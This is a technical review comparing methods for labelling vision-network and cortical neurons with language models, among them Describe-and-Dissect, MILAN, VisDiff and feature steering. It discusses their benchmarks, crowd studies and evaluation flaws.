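The value in V4 stays level even though the summarizer changed the captions a lot, as shown by the alignment of only 0.36 between captions and hypotheses. The summarizer apparently removed content that had little to do with the neurons, as intended. In V1 the alignment is about the same, at 0.38, but there the summarizer removed content relevant to the neurons.

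One possible reason is that hypotheses about V1 neurons all use much the same vocabulary of oriented edges, stripe widths and contrast, so the paragraphs for two neurons that prefer different angles look nearly identical to a text model. The captions still mention the fences, feathers or blinds in the top images, which may give some information about the pattern even though no V1 neuron responds to fences as such.

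LaVCa found that a 12-word sentence predicts voxel responses as well as many captions do, but there could still be a large loss in V1. LaVCa's best-scoring voxels are probably mostly in higher areas, where categories like food, people and rooms matter, and the score there comes from captions that name such things.

The first drop in the table, from 0.52 to 0.36, is harder to interpret because the vectors change from a vision model's to a text model's. The captions may lack information, or the text model may represent it less well. Lad and colleagues use a small version of Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, and Bavaresco and colleagues found that the choice of text model matters a great deal. In their tests on human face, body and place areas, the best captions with the best text models matched the brain's similarity patterns as accurately as image features did. Those areas respond to categories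 with common names, so what V4 responds to may be harder to describe, but a larger text model might also shrink the drop.

The later rows also indicate that some of the apparent loss in the text stages came from the measurement. The generator receives only text from the hypothesis, so the regenerated images can't contain more information about the neuron than the hypothesis did. Yet their alignment is higher, at 0.43 in V4 against 0.36 for the hypotheses. Lad and colleagues interpret this as the generator partly reversing the compression. It fills in what such a scene usually looks like, and DINOv3 and the digital twin can then compare the result directly with real images.

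The rows that use DINOv3 give the cleanest comparison, since the same model measures both. From the original images to the regenerated ones, alignment falls from 0.52 to 0.43 in V4 and from 0.62 to 0.34 in V1. By this measure, converting the images to language and back loses about 18% of the alignment in V4 and 45% in V1. These losses include any errors that Imagen makes, which may be large in V1 because Imagen only approximates the requested angle and width of stripes.

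### Shared training data and simulated neurons

Lad and colleagues warn that almost every part of their pipeline has some link to ImageNet. The exemplars come from it, the V4 twin builds on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet-like training, and the training data of Gemini and Imagen overlap with it heavily. Gemini therefore describes common ImageNet features well, Imagen draws them well and the twin responds to them predictably, so a hypothesis can pass the pipeline's test even if the real neuron would behave differently. Random photographs do far worse on the same twin, so this bias can't be the full explanation. But the comparison doesn't show that the hypotheses would hold for images outside ImageNet's range, such as drawings or scientific images, and Lad and colleagues recommend repeating the study with such images and with twins trained on other data.

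The results may also depend on the wording of the prompt for the hypotheses. Lad and colleagues refined it by hand on a small set of V4 neurons that they kept out of the main analysis, and they didn't test how much the wording matters. Because they used only V4 neurons for this, a prompt developed on V1 neurons might lose less at the summarizing stage in V1.

No monkey saw any of the generated images. The digital twin supplied every response in the closed loop and in the similarity analysis, so the percentages describe how well the hypotheses fit the twin. Lad and colleagues note that earlier work confirmed the predictions of similar twins in living animals, and they call direct recordings an essential next step. Responses to generated pictures are harder for a twin to predict than responses to photographs, because it was trained on responses to natural images. A generated picture could also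 activate the twin strongly because of an error in the twin.

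## Captions first, or images straight to a vision-language model

GPT-3.5 Turbo accepts only text, so Describe-and-Dissect needs a separate captioner. A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so it could process all of a unit's exemplars together and write the candidate labels itself. This would remove captioning, one of the steps that lose information.

### The case for comparing text

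Lad and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro caption every image separately instead of comparing the images directly. They argue that vision-language models struggle to compare many images at once, especially when the images share a low-level property, such as orientation or contour shape, that doesn't match any common word. Language models compare texts much more reliably. They also argue that a model reading captions invents fewer similarities, because it has to base them on what the captions contain.

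These arguments explain the design but don't test it. The studies that Lad and colleagues cite on comparing images date from 2024 and 2025, so they presumably tested older models than Gemini 3.0 Pro. Belem and colleagues found that a model can invent a common theme from text too. A captioner is itself a vision-language model, and Lad and colleagues warn that such models tend to focus on objects and scenes instead of geometry. This weakness can affect a caption as easily as a comparison.

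A clearer advantage of captions is that people can read them. When a label contains a wrong detail, such as "resting" for the unit that seems to respond to animal ears, a researcher can search the captions to find which exemplars it came from. Lad and colleagues could check their captions by drawing pictures from them, but a model that goes straight from images to a label produces nothing comparable to check. A pipeline can also caption a photograph once and reuse the text for every unit that the photograph excites, although this doesn't help with crops, which differ from unit to unit.

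### What separate captions miss

A captioner that processes one image at a time has no access to the other exemplars. If a unit's exemplars are a radiator, a zebra, a fence and a barcode, the captioner may describe the radiator without mentioning its stripes. A model given all four images together could detect the stripes on the zebra and then check for them on the radiator. GPT-4o often left spatial relations out of its captions but answered correctly when asked about them, so prompting a model to look for a feature can matter as much as its ability to detect it.

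Activation maps are also hard to put into words. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, used GPT-4o to explain neurons in LLaVA 1.5, an openly available vision-language model. For text, they listed each word fragment with its activation. For images, they first tried a similar list, using a model called VQ-GAN to convert the picture into code numbers and pairing each code with an activation. This failed, they believe, because GPT-4o needed far more examples to learn the codes than they could fit into its input.

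They instead gave GPT-4o the picture, shaded so that strongly activated patches look clearer than the rest. Only a model that accepts images can use this input. The crops in Describe-and-Dissect are a partial substitute, because they show the captioner which region matters but not how the activation varies within it.

### Replacing both models with GPT-4o

Bai and colleagues tried GPT-4o in place of both BLIP and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They show the two sets of labels side by side for example units, without ratings or similarity scores. Many of the labels are similar, which they attribute to the large overlap between the GPT models. They think the original pipeline does better where BLIP's captions are better than GPT-4o's, and they argue that using two models lets people pick a specialised one for each task.

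This experiment can't show which design is better, because it changes the captioner and the language model at the same time. Bai and colleagues also don't say whether GPT-4o was given the exemplars together or captioned them one by one. If it captioned them one by one, they tested a different captioner, not the direct route.

### Captions and images on the same benchmark

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made a more controlled comparison, using the models of the time, in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*. Their task was to describe how one set of images differs from another, which is close to labelling a unit with a contrast set.

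They built 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. For 150 pairs, GPT-4 wrote two sentences per pair, and a web search supplied the images. The sentences differ a lot in the easy pairs and only subtly in the hard ones, such as people practising yoga in the mountains and people meditating there. The other 37 pairs compare ordinary ImageNet images with altered versions, such as cartoons or scenes at dusk, and mostly differ in style.

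Both methods used 20 images from each set. In the caption method, BLIP-2 captioned each image and GPT-4 proposed differences from the captions. In the image method, GPT-4V proposed differences from a single grid of all 40 images. CLIP then ranked each method's proposals by how well they separated the full sets. GPT-4 graded each proposal as a match (1), a partial match (0.5) or a miss (0), and its grades had a correlation of 0.80 with people's grades.

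| Image sets | Pairs | Captions, top proposal | Images, top proposal | Captions, best of top five | Images, best of top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Hard | 50 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Mostly style | 37 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The caption method wins by a large margin against LLaVA-1.5 on the image grid but not against GPT-4V, a stronger model, although Dunlap and colleagues write that it does so consistently. Averaged over all 187 pairs, the top proposal scores 0.75 with captions and 0.78 with GPT-4V on images, and the best of the top five scores 0.90 and 0.88. On the hard sets, captions lead by 0.04 for the top proposal, which equals two pairs out of 50. Dunlap and colleagues chose captions for their final system, VisDiff, partly because GPT-4V cost more.

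Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the image method did worse on the hard sets because squeezing 40 images into one grid destroyed visual detail. Newer models don't need the grid. Gemma 3, a 2025 model from Google, accepts several images at once and processes each at 896 by 896 pixels. The benchmark also suits captions, because most of its image sets came from searches for a sentence, so a sentence can express the difference between them. For many units in early layers, a sentence can't express what sets their images apart.

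Another experiment in the same paper shows more clearly what captions lose. Dunlap and colleagues ranked the caption method's proposals in different ways. In one version, LLaVA-1.5 looked at each image and answered whether the proposed description fitted it. In another, the text-only model Vicuna-1.5 answered the same question from BLIP-2's caption of the image. The top proposal scored 0.38 with images and 0.31 with captions on the hard sets, and 0.78 with images and 0.42 with captions on the style sets. The difference in models may explain some of the gap, but BLIP-2's captions probably seldom mention that a picture is a cartoon or shows dusk.

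Later work on comparing image sets builds on VisDiff. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) also criticises BLIP-2's captions as too generic, and replaces the individual captions with a graph that describes each whole set. *RadDiff* (2026) adapts VisDiff's two stages to radiology images, and argues that no existing model can reliably reason over two sets of thousands of images. This is a good reason to sample the images first, but not to prefer captions to pictures. The first stage of *RadDiff* uses only 20 images per set, the same number given to GPT-4V in 2023.

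### Activating a feature and asking the model what it sees

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, test a method that labels features instead of single units and needs no exemplars. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large fixed set. Each direction is one feature. Their set has 8,192 directions, and the autoencoder uses 25 of them for each image patch.

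The method, called steering, works on the vision encoder of a vision-language model, which is the part that turns an image into one vector per patch for the language model to read. Ferrando and colleagues give the model a plain white image. At a chosen layer of the encoder, they add the feature's direction $d$ to the vector $z_j$ of every patch $j$:

$$z_j \leftarrow z_j + \alpha d,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and comes from tests on 500 features. The rest of the model then runs as usual, and the prompt asks for a one-sentence description of the highlighted element in the image. If the feature stands for foliage, the model should describe foliage even though the picture is blank.

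They compare steering with the direct route, which shows the same model the five images that activate the feature most. One version masks the inactive patches, and the other overlays a green heatmap on the active ones. A hybrid method shows the model the same five images and adds the feature's direction while the model processes them.

The table gives the AUC, as in CoSy, with random ImageNet photographs as the controls. Gemma 3 27B was the explainer for the Gemma features, and InternVL3-14B was the explainer for its own features.

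| Method | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank image | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Top five images, masked | 0.723 | 0.782 | 0.768 |
| Top five images, heatmap | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| Hybrid, masked | 0.788 | 0.810 | 0.823 |
| Hybrid, heatmap | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

Steering alone generally does worst, but it adds information that the images don't supply, since the hybrid beats the direct route in every matched comparison. Ferrando and colleagues write that the hybrid is best on all their measures, but in Gemma's later layer, steering alone has the best overlap between the region a description picks out and the region where the feature is active (0.204, against at most 0.196 for the others).

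How the activation map is shown also affects the results. In Gemma's middle layer, switching from masks to heatmaps raises the AUC of the direct route by 0.068, about as much as adding steering does. In InternVL3, the same switch raises it by only 0.007.

When Ferrando and colleagues added random directions of the same length instead of the feature's, the AUC on 1,000 features fell from 0.691 to 0.439, so the steered descriptions do depend on the feature. They should still be read with some caution, because Gemma 3 27B, the largest model, described a stylised bird in flight when given the blank image with no feature added. The 4B and 12B versions correctly described a blank white space, although larger models gave better steered descriptions overall.

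Steering does seem to help with incidental content. For one feature, the direct route gave "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering described a dense cluster of thin branches with berries and the hybrid gave "Flowering tree branch". Ferrando and colleagues took the 300 features on which the overlap scores of steering and the direct route differed most, and counted how often a method described an animal where steering had described a background. With masks, the direct route did this for 23 of Gemma's 300 features. With heatmaps, it did so for 125, which they print as 47.7% but is actually 41.7%. The hybrid reduced that count only to 116.

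These counts don't measure how common the error is, because the 300 features were the most extreme cases. Steering's count of zero is also true by definition. Still, the examples show that giving a model the images directly doesn't stop it from naming the bird instead of the branch.

Steering also produced descriptions of properties that photo captions tend to omit, including a blurred background that creates a sense of depth and converging lines that create perspective. Ferrando and colleagues call these two examples anecdotal.

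The method can't label the units of an ordinary image classifier such as ResNet-50, because no language model has learned to read that network's activations. Training a connection between the two would mean the method was no longer training-free. Ferrando and colleagues also didn't include a caption-first method, so their scores compare ways of using images but don't show whether captions would have done better or worse.

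### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would use the same vision-language model for both routes. In the caption route, the model would describe each exemplar in a separate call and then compare the descriptions. In the direct route, it would receive the same exemplars in one call, each at full size. Both routes would use the same crops or heatmaps, produce the same number of candidate labels and pass them to the same ranking stage.

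A comparison of the two routes should vary the number of exemplars, because the direct route may do well with few images and badly with many. Ferrando and colleagues use five, Lad and colleagues 15 and Hoang and colleagues 36. The comparison should test the caption route with both short and dense captions. It should use units from the hidden layers, since final-layer units are too easy to label.

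The test would also need many units. If each label is simply right or wrong and each route is right about 60% of the time, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.24}{n}}$$

for $n$ units, assuming that the two routes make their errors independently. Detecting a gap of 0.04, the size that Dunlap and colleagues found on the hard sets, at two standard errors would take about 1,200 units. Fewer would be enough if both routes tend to fail on the same ones.

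A third route is also worth including, in which the model proposes labels from the captions and then checks each one against the exemplar images. This would keep the readable text and let the model look for a property missing from some captions. The ranking experiment by Dunlap and colleagues suggests that the second look would help, because the model that checked descriptions against images did better than the one that checked them against captions on all four groups of image sets.

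## Pipelines against trained decoders

MILAN, the decoder that Hernandez and colleagues describe in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, also processes all of a unit's exemplars together and writes a description without captioning them first. Unlike a general vision-language model, it was trained on human descriptions of units. Comparing it with Describe-and-Dissect therefore partly tests whether a modest number of purpose-written descriptions can match the far larger collections of ordinary captions used to train BLIP.

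### How MILAN picks a description

MILAN's training data, MILANNOTATIONS, covers units from seven networks: four image classifiers and two image generators, each trained on ImageNet or Places365, and a transformer trained on ImageNet without labels. For each unit, three crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at the unit's 15 exemplars with the strongly activated regions highlighted, and each worker summarized everything inside those regions in one sentence. Hernandez and colleagues collected new descriptions because existing caption datasets describe the scene in a single photograph, which often isn't what a unit responds to.

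Two models were trained on this data. The first estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would write the description $d$ for the exemplars $E$. It adapts an image captioner from 2015. An ordinary image classifier turns each exemplar into a vector, giving the most weight to the region highlighted by the activation mask, and a small recurrent network generates words from all 15 vectors. The second model uses only text and estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ for a unit, whatever its exemplars.

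MILAN generates 50 descriptions that are likely under the first model and keeps the one with the highest value of

$$\text{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the exemplars, which measures how much more likely the description becomes once the exemplars are known. The second term penalizes stock phrases. Suppose people write "colorful objects" 100 times as often as "dog noses" across all units. With $\lambda = 1$, "dog noses" scores higher whenever its probability given the exemplars is more than 1% of that of "colorful objects". With $\lambda = 0.2$ the threshold is about 40%, because $100^{0.2} \approx 2.5$. Hernandez and colleagues weakened the penalty because the full version also discourages common words such as "the" and produces clumsy phrases.

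"Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features" tests MILAN by leaving one network out of the training data and comparing MILAN's descriptions of that network's units with human descriptions. The table gives the BERTScores.

| Network left out | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Annotators compared with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
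| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The penalty helps on every network, though hardly at all on the last. (These scores are much lower than the BERTScores around 0.8 that Bai and colleagues report, probably because the two groups used differently scaled versions of the measure.)

MILAN also agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with one another, but this doesn't make its descriptions better than a person's. MILAN's descriptions average 2.7 words, against 4.5 for the annotators', and use about 1,000 different words, against 4,600. A short, conventional phrase is likely to resemble several people's answers. The scores for MILAN and for the annotators may also combine the three annotations in different ways.

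Some of MILAN's errors come from gaps in its training data. It gave the label "noodle dishes" to a unit that responds to brass instruments and other things, and "similar color patterns" to a unit for sea life. In another case, it described the athletes instead of the highlighted crowd.

Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) build a second trained decoder, *DeVil*, to test whether a better language model would help. They train a small transformer on three million captioned web images to convert a vision network's features into ten vectors. These vectors start the prompt for OPT-125M, an existing language model that stays unchanged. The system can then describe what a layer encodes at one place in one picture.

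To describe units, Dani and colleagues trained DeViL on MILANNOTATIONS instead and averaged its input over the 15 masked exemplars. Its BERTScore over 13 tests on held-out units was 0.382, against 0.362 for MILAN. ClipCap, another captioner, reached 0.381 after the same training. Both DeViL and ClipCap train only the part that converts image features into the start of a prompt for an existing language model, so their similar scores are unsurprising. DeViL scored clearly higher than ClipCap on measures that count matching words and phrases.

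Bai and colleagues compared Describe-and-Dissect with MILAN but not with DeViL.

### Class names on the final layer

The first comparison uses the 1,000 units in ResNet-50's final layer, whose class names serve as correct answers.

| Similarity to the class name | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP cosine | 0.7080 | 0.7598 |
| mpnet cosine | 0.2788 | 0.4588 |
| BERTScore | 0.8206 | 0.8286 |

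Describe-and-Dissect leads on all three measures. The mpnet gap is the most informative, since CLIP cosine and BERTScore are high even for phrases with little in common. Bai and colleagues left out CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection because their concept lists can include the class names.

The test favours the pipeline in one respect, because the right answers are names of things and BLIP learned from captions that name things. MILAN learned from phrases like "long, thin objects", written by people who spent about 30 seconds on a set of image fragments. Such phrases may suit a middle layer, but they are far from a class name even when they describe the pictures accurately. The result shows that the pipeline is better at naming objects, which is only part of labelling a hidden unit.

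### The crowd study

For hidden layers, Bai and colleagues had crowd workers evaluate the labels. They drew 200 random units from each of four layers of ResNet-50, and 50 units from each of four layers of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. For each unit, three workers each looked at ten highly activating images with the labels from four methods, rated each label from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and then picked the best one.

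| Method | ResNet-50, mean rating | ResNet-50, chosen as best (%) | ResNet-18, mean rating | ResNet-18, chosen as best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.71 | 3.33 | 12.62 |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.29 | 3.14 | 13.32 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.11 | 3.52 | 19.39 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.89 | 4.14 | 54.67 |

On ResNet-50, the reported margins of error are about 0.03 for each mean, so chance can't explain the 0.94 difference between MILAN and the pipeline. MILAN's ratings are close to 3, meaning "neither agree nor disagree", and workers picked its label about half as often as they would have by choosing at random among four. Unfamiliarity with the networks is a poor explanation for these results, because MILAN's training data includes a larger ResNet trained on each of the same two image collections.

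However, the conditions of the study favour the pipeline. Describe-and-Dissect selected the ten images by mean activation, apparently including its own crops, so workers judged its labels against the kind of images that BLIP had captioned. MILAN's labels describe a different set, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that images chosen by maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better.

The workers also saw the images without highlighting. MILAN describes only the highlighted regions, so a label such as "dog noses" can look wrong next to ten photographs of whole dogs. Bai and colleagues left out the highlighting because their crops give similar information, but that is true only for the images they cropped.

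The wording of the question matters too. Workers judged whether a label accurately describes "most" of the ten images, which is close to the majority rule in the summarizer's prompt. MILAN's annotators, however, were told to summarize everything in the regions, even if the regions showed several different things.

How much of the 0.94 these conditions explain is unknown, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because CLIP-Dissect also finished 0.48 behind the pipeline on ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect isn't tied to highlighted regions, and its own crowd study, by Oikarinen and Weng, used the same setup of ten top images, three raters per unit and a five-point scale. The choice of images and the missing highlights may still account for part of MILAN's deficit. Oikarinen and Weng also helped create Describe-and-Dissect, so the comparison isn't an outside check on either method.

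Bai and colleagues discarded an answer as invalid if the worker's favourite label was not among those the same worker had rated highest. This left 1,744 of 2,400 answers for ResNet-50 and 443 of 600 for ResNet-18. The rule doesn't depend on which method produced a label, so it doesn't obviously favour any method. But it ensures that the favourite in every kept answer also has the top rating, so the share of favourites doesn't independently confirm the ratings.

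The discarded 27% also suggest how careless the remaining answers might be. A worker who clicks at random on all four ratings and on the favourite passes the check with probability

$$\sum_{r=1}^{5} \frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{r}{5}\right)^3 = 0.36.$$

If all the discarded answers came from such workers, then about 43% of the original answers were random, and about a fifth of the kept ones still are. Random answers pull every method's rating towards 3 and its share of favourites towards 25%. They would make the gap between the methods look smaller than it is, but wouldn't change their order. They also make the absolute ratings hard to trust, including the high rating of 4.15.

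The more serious limitation is that workers saw only the top images. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a crowd study that covers more of each unit's activation range. It used 90 images per unit, with two raters per image, for 100 random units in each of two networks. It compares five methods, including Describe-and-Dissect and CLIP-Dissect but not MILAN. CLIP-Dissect came second, behind a method based on the image-text model SigLIP. Describe-and-Dissect did about as well as the other two methods, with some variation between the networks.

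CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect therefore rank in the opposite order from Bai and colleagues' study. *Beyond Top Activations* links the weaker results to a focus on highly activating images, which makes labels too specific to describe lower activations. It also notes that methods based on language models vary more in quality and give some units poor labels.

The pipeline's lead over a dictionary of single words thus seems to depend on which images the raters see. Its lead over MILAN was about twice as large, but neither study tested that lead on weaker activations.

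### A constant label that beats every method

MILANNOTATIONS seems ideal for testing these methods on hidden units, because people wrote its descriptions without any of the methods in mind. Bai and colleagues used it to test labels for 103 units from the four intermediate layers of ResNet-152. They kept only "reliable" units, those where at least two of the three annotations had a CLIP cosine similarity above 0.81. This time they ranked images by maximum activation, as Hernandez and colleagues had, and used a version of MILAN trained on Places365. They also tested giving every unit the same label, "depictions".

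| Similarity to the human annotations | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect | "depictions" for every unit | Annotators compared with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP cosine | 0.7698 | 0.7390 | 0.7766 | 0.7864 | 0.7884 |
| mpnet cosine | 0.1391 | 0.1970 | 0.1089 | 0.2496 | 0.1215 |
| BERTScore | 0.8472 | 0.8368 | 0.8489 | 0.8541 | 0.8482 |

Averaged over the layers, "depictions" beats all three methods on all three measures, although Describe-and-Dissect scores slightly higher in the last layer on two of them. Among the three methods, CLIP-Dissect ranks first on mpnet and last on CLIP cosine and BERTScore. Describe-and-Dissect leads MILAN by less than 0.01 on CLIP cosine and BERTScore but trails it on mpnet. Bai and colleagues conclude that the dataset is too noisy to serve as ground truth.

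The last column supports them. Even on the units they had selected for agreement, two people's descriptions of the same unit are barely more similar to each other by CLIP cosine than one person's description is to the word "depictions", and they are less similar by the other two measures. But annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. For one unit, three people wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three could be fair accounts of the same pictures, one listing the things, one naming the shape and one picking an example. A text model has no access to the pictures and gives these phrases low similarity.

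The similarity scores are also at fault, because they reward a label for resembling annotations in general. Treat each text as a vector of length 1, and suppose that all annotations share a component of size $a$ along one direction, which stands for the typical way people describe pictures. A generic label that points in exactly that direction has a cosine of $a$ with every annotation. Two annotations that share nothing else have a cosine of

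$$a \cdot a = a^2,$$

which is smaller, since $a$ is less than 1. The empty label therefore beats a second annotator unless the two annotators agree on a good deal of specific content.

On mpnet, "depictions" scores 0.25, so $a$ is at least that large, and annotations of unrelated units should have a cosine of at least 0.06. Annotations of the same unit reach 0.12. On this reading, agreement between two people about a particular unit adds at most 0.06 to the score, which makes it very hard to tell a good method from a bad one.

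MILAN's formula penalizes phrases like "depictions" that would fit any unit, but the evaluation does not. A simple fix would be to measure how often a label is closer to the annotations of its own unit than to those of another unit drawn at random. A method that gave every unit the same label would be right half the time, and any method with information about the units should do better.

The problem extends to the scores that Hernandez and colleagues and Dani and colleagues report, which also measure similarity to MILANNOTATIONS. DeViL's gain of 0.02 over MILAN could come from slightly more typical wording. But generic wording doesn't always score higher, since MILAN's penalty on stock phrases raised its BERTScore on all four networks. Neither group reports a constant label as a baseline. The final-layer comparison remains the cleaner evidence for the pipeline because it uses each unit's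 one correct class name instead of noisy annotations, but it covers only easy units.

### Evaluations by other groups

CoSy, which grades a label by generating images of it, also evaluates MILAN. Kopf and colleagues applied CoSy to 50 random units near the end of each of six networks. The comparison included INVERT, which picks the annotated concept whose images the unit best separates from other images. The table gives the average AUC. An unrelated label would score 0.5.

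| Network and training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN's result on the ImageNet ResNet-50 is no better than the 0.44 to 0.49 that Kopf and colleagues measured for randomly chosen labels on output units. This may understate the quality of its labels, because several are abstract, such as "white areas" and "nothing", and an image generator can't do much with a prompt like "nothing". Even that label may make sense. In one example from Bai and colleagues, MILAN labelled a unit "Nothing" where the pipeline returned "dark-themed imagery" and CLIP-Dissect "darkness". An annotator who sees only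 black regions could easily write that there is nothing in them.

Kopf and colleagues didn't test Describe-and-Dissect, but its CoSy scores from Zaigrajew and colleagues can be compared indirectly with MILAN's, because both studies include CLIP-Dissect. On units near the end of an ImageNet ResNet-50, MILAN scored about 0.5 below CLIP-Dissect in the first study, and Describe-and-Dissect scored only 0.02 below it in the second. CLIP-Dissect's own score differs by 0.08 between the studies because their settings differ, but Describe-and-Dissect still comes out far ahead of MILAN. The comparison is also biased towards Describe-and-Dissect, which chooses its labels partly by how strongly generated images activate the unit.

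Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), in *SAND*, present another method that uses CLIP. It masks the parts of each image that don't activate the unit. They generated images from the labels that four methods gave to units in ResNet-50, and counted how many activated the unit as strongly as its top 0.1% of inputs. On average, 9.6% of the images from MILAN's labels did so, compared with 12.4% for Network Dissection, 15.7% for CLIP-Dissect and 23.2% for their own method. MILAN came last again, but its labels did far better than the 0.1% expected by chance, so they contain information about the units.

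Describe-and-Dissect isn't among the four methods. Oikarinen and Weng worked on both SAND and Describe-and-Dissect, so the study is only partly independent. The study and CoSy both depend on what an image generator can produce, so their results don't count as separate confirmations that MILAN is poor at low-level properties.

MILAN's labels were weaker than CLIP-Dissect's in these evaluations, and the crowd study by Bai and colleagues suggests the same. The evidence that the pipeline labels units better than MILAN is therefore fairly strong, though mostly indirect, but the evidence that it does better than CLIP-Dissect is much weaker.

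These results don't show that training on human annotations is a bad idea, because the comparison changes both the kind of training and the age of the models. MILAN combines a 2015 captioning design with recurrent networks trained from scratch on 60,000 short descriptions, while Describe-and-Dissect uses models from 2022 and 2023 that learned from far more data. To separate the two factors, someone could fine-tune a modern vision-language model on MILANNOTATIONS and compare it with a pipeline built on the same model. DeViL is a step in that direction, but its language model has only 125 million parameters, and Dani and colleagues tested it against the same noisy annotations.

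### Computing time, commercial models and training data

MILAN has a large up-front cost. Hernandez and colleagues paid $0.08 per annotation, and each took about 30 seconds, so 60,000 annotations come to $4,800 and about 500 hours of work. After that, labelling another unit takes only a small network and should be quick. Describe-and-Dissect has no such up-front cost but takes 38.8 seconds per unit on a V100, or about 216 hours on one card for 20,000 units, the number in MILANNOTATIONS.

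For a single network of a few thousand units, the pipeline clearly takes fewer resources, unless someone else has already trained a decoder that is good enough. For a project that labels hundreds of thousands of units, the trained decoder becomes attractive. DeViL needed 24 hours of training on an A100, a faster card, but its main version learned from web captions, which cost nothing to annotate.

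GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only part of the pipeline that runs on a company's servers, since BLIP, Stable Diffusion and CLIP are all openly available. If the company changes or withdraws the model, nobody can reproduce the published labels exactly. The owner of a trained decoder can keep its weights and get the same labels years later. A pipeline with an open summarizer has the same advantage, and Bai and colleagues' small test with LLaMA2 and the larger tests on text functions and fMRI voxels suggest that a good open model performs nearly as well.

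MILAN's dependence on its training data is harder to remove. Its BERTScores were between 0.28 and 0.52 on held-out units from networks it had trained on, and between 0.27 and 0.35 on networks that differed in architecture, image collection or task. The drop was largest for the image generators, from about 0.5 to 0.34 when MILAN had trained only on classifiers. MILAN still beat Network Dissection on unseen classifiers, so the decoder generalizes, but users get no warning when a unit is unlike those in its training data.

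Every network in MILANNOTATIONS processes or generates ordinary photographs. For a network that processes medical scans, MILAN would probably need new annotations from people who can interpret them, at far more than eight cents each. Bai and colleagues adapted their pipeline to satellite images by changing the probe set and the summarizer's prompt. Srinivas and colleagues adapted theirs to chest X-rays with a new list of concepts, taken partly from the class names of X-ray datasets and partly from GPT-3.5. Both changes take hours instead of months. But BLIP also learned from web images, and a captioner trained on few X-rays may describe every exemplar as "an x-ray of a chest".

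## Polysemantic and abstract units

Bai and colleagues chose the units for their crowd study at random, so the average ratings mix easy and hard units. They give no separate scores for polysemantic or abstract units. The pipeline's design allows a rough prediction of what happens to a hard unit at each stage, and the four failures they publish fit it well.

### A unit with two triggers

Suppose a unit responds to sharks and to car wheels, and six of its ten exemplars show sharks while four show wheels. BLIP should caption all ten well, because both things have common names. Since most of the captions mention sharks, the five candidates under the majority prompt might be "Sharks", "Swimming Shark", "Large Fish", "Ocean Wildlife" and "Marine Predators", none of which covers wheels.

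Stable Diffusion then draws 50 pictures, and none of them needs to contain a wheel. Shark pictures do excite the unit, so "Sharks" probably takes first place and the multiplier of 4. Its similarity to the exemplars is an average over sharks and wheels. Kopf and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.72 between generated images and photographs of the same class. If a shark picture and a wheel photograph score 0.50, which is a guess, the average is

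$$s = \frac{6 \times 0.72 + 4 \times 0.50}{10} = 0.632,$$

and the final score is 2.53. Had all ten exemplars shown sharks, it would have been 2.88. The wheels lower the scores of the other four candidates by about as much, so the order stays the same and the output gives no sign that a trigger is missing.

The pipeline could detect the problem with almost no extra computation by averaging the image similarities for each exemplar separately. Six exemplars would average near 0.72 and four near 0.50, and a person could then look at those four.

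If "Car Wheels" reached the list of candidates, its similarity to the exemplars would be 0.588. This is too close to 0.632 to change the order set by the activations, so the label would name whichever trigger excites the unit more. Ranking can therefore change which trigger the label names, but the label can name both only if a single candidate does.

If five of the captioned images show sharks and five show wheels, the summarizer may name both or choose a phrase broad enough to cover all ten, such as "smooth objects". Images generated from that phrase might contain neither sharks nor wheels, but the ranking stage would still return a label.

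Chance decides which of these cases occurs. If a unit's strongest activations come equally often from both triggers, and each exemplar is an independent draw, the probability of an exact five-to-five split is

$$\binom{10}{5} \Big/ 2^{10} \approx 25\%.$$

About three quarters of balanced units would therefore still have a majority of one kind among their exemplars, and would probably get a one-sided label. The exemplars would also have a 35% chance of missing a trigger that causes 10% of the strongest activations.

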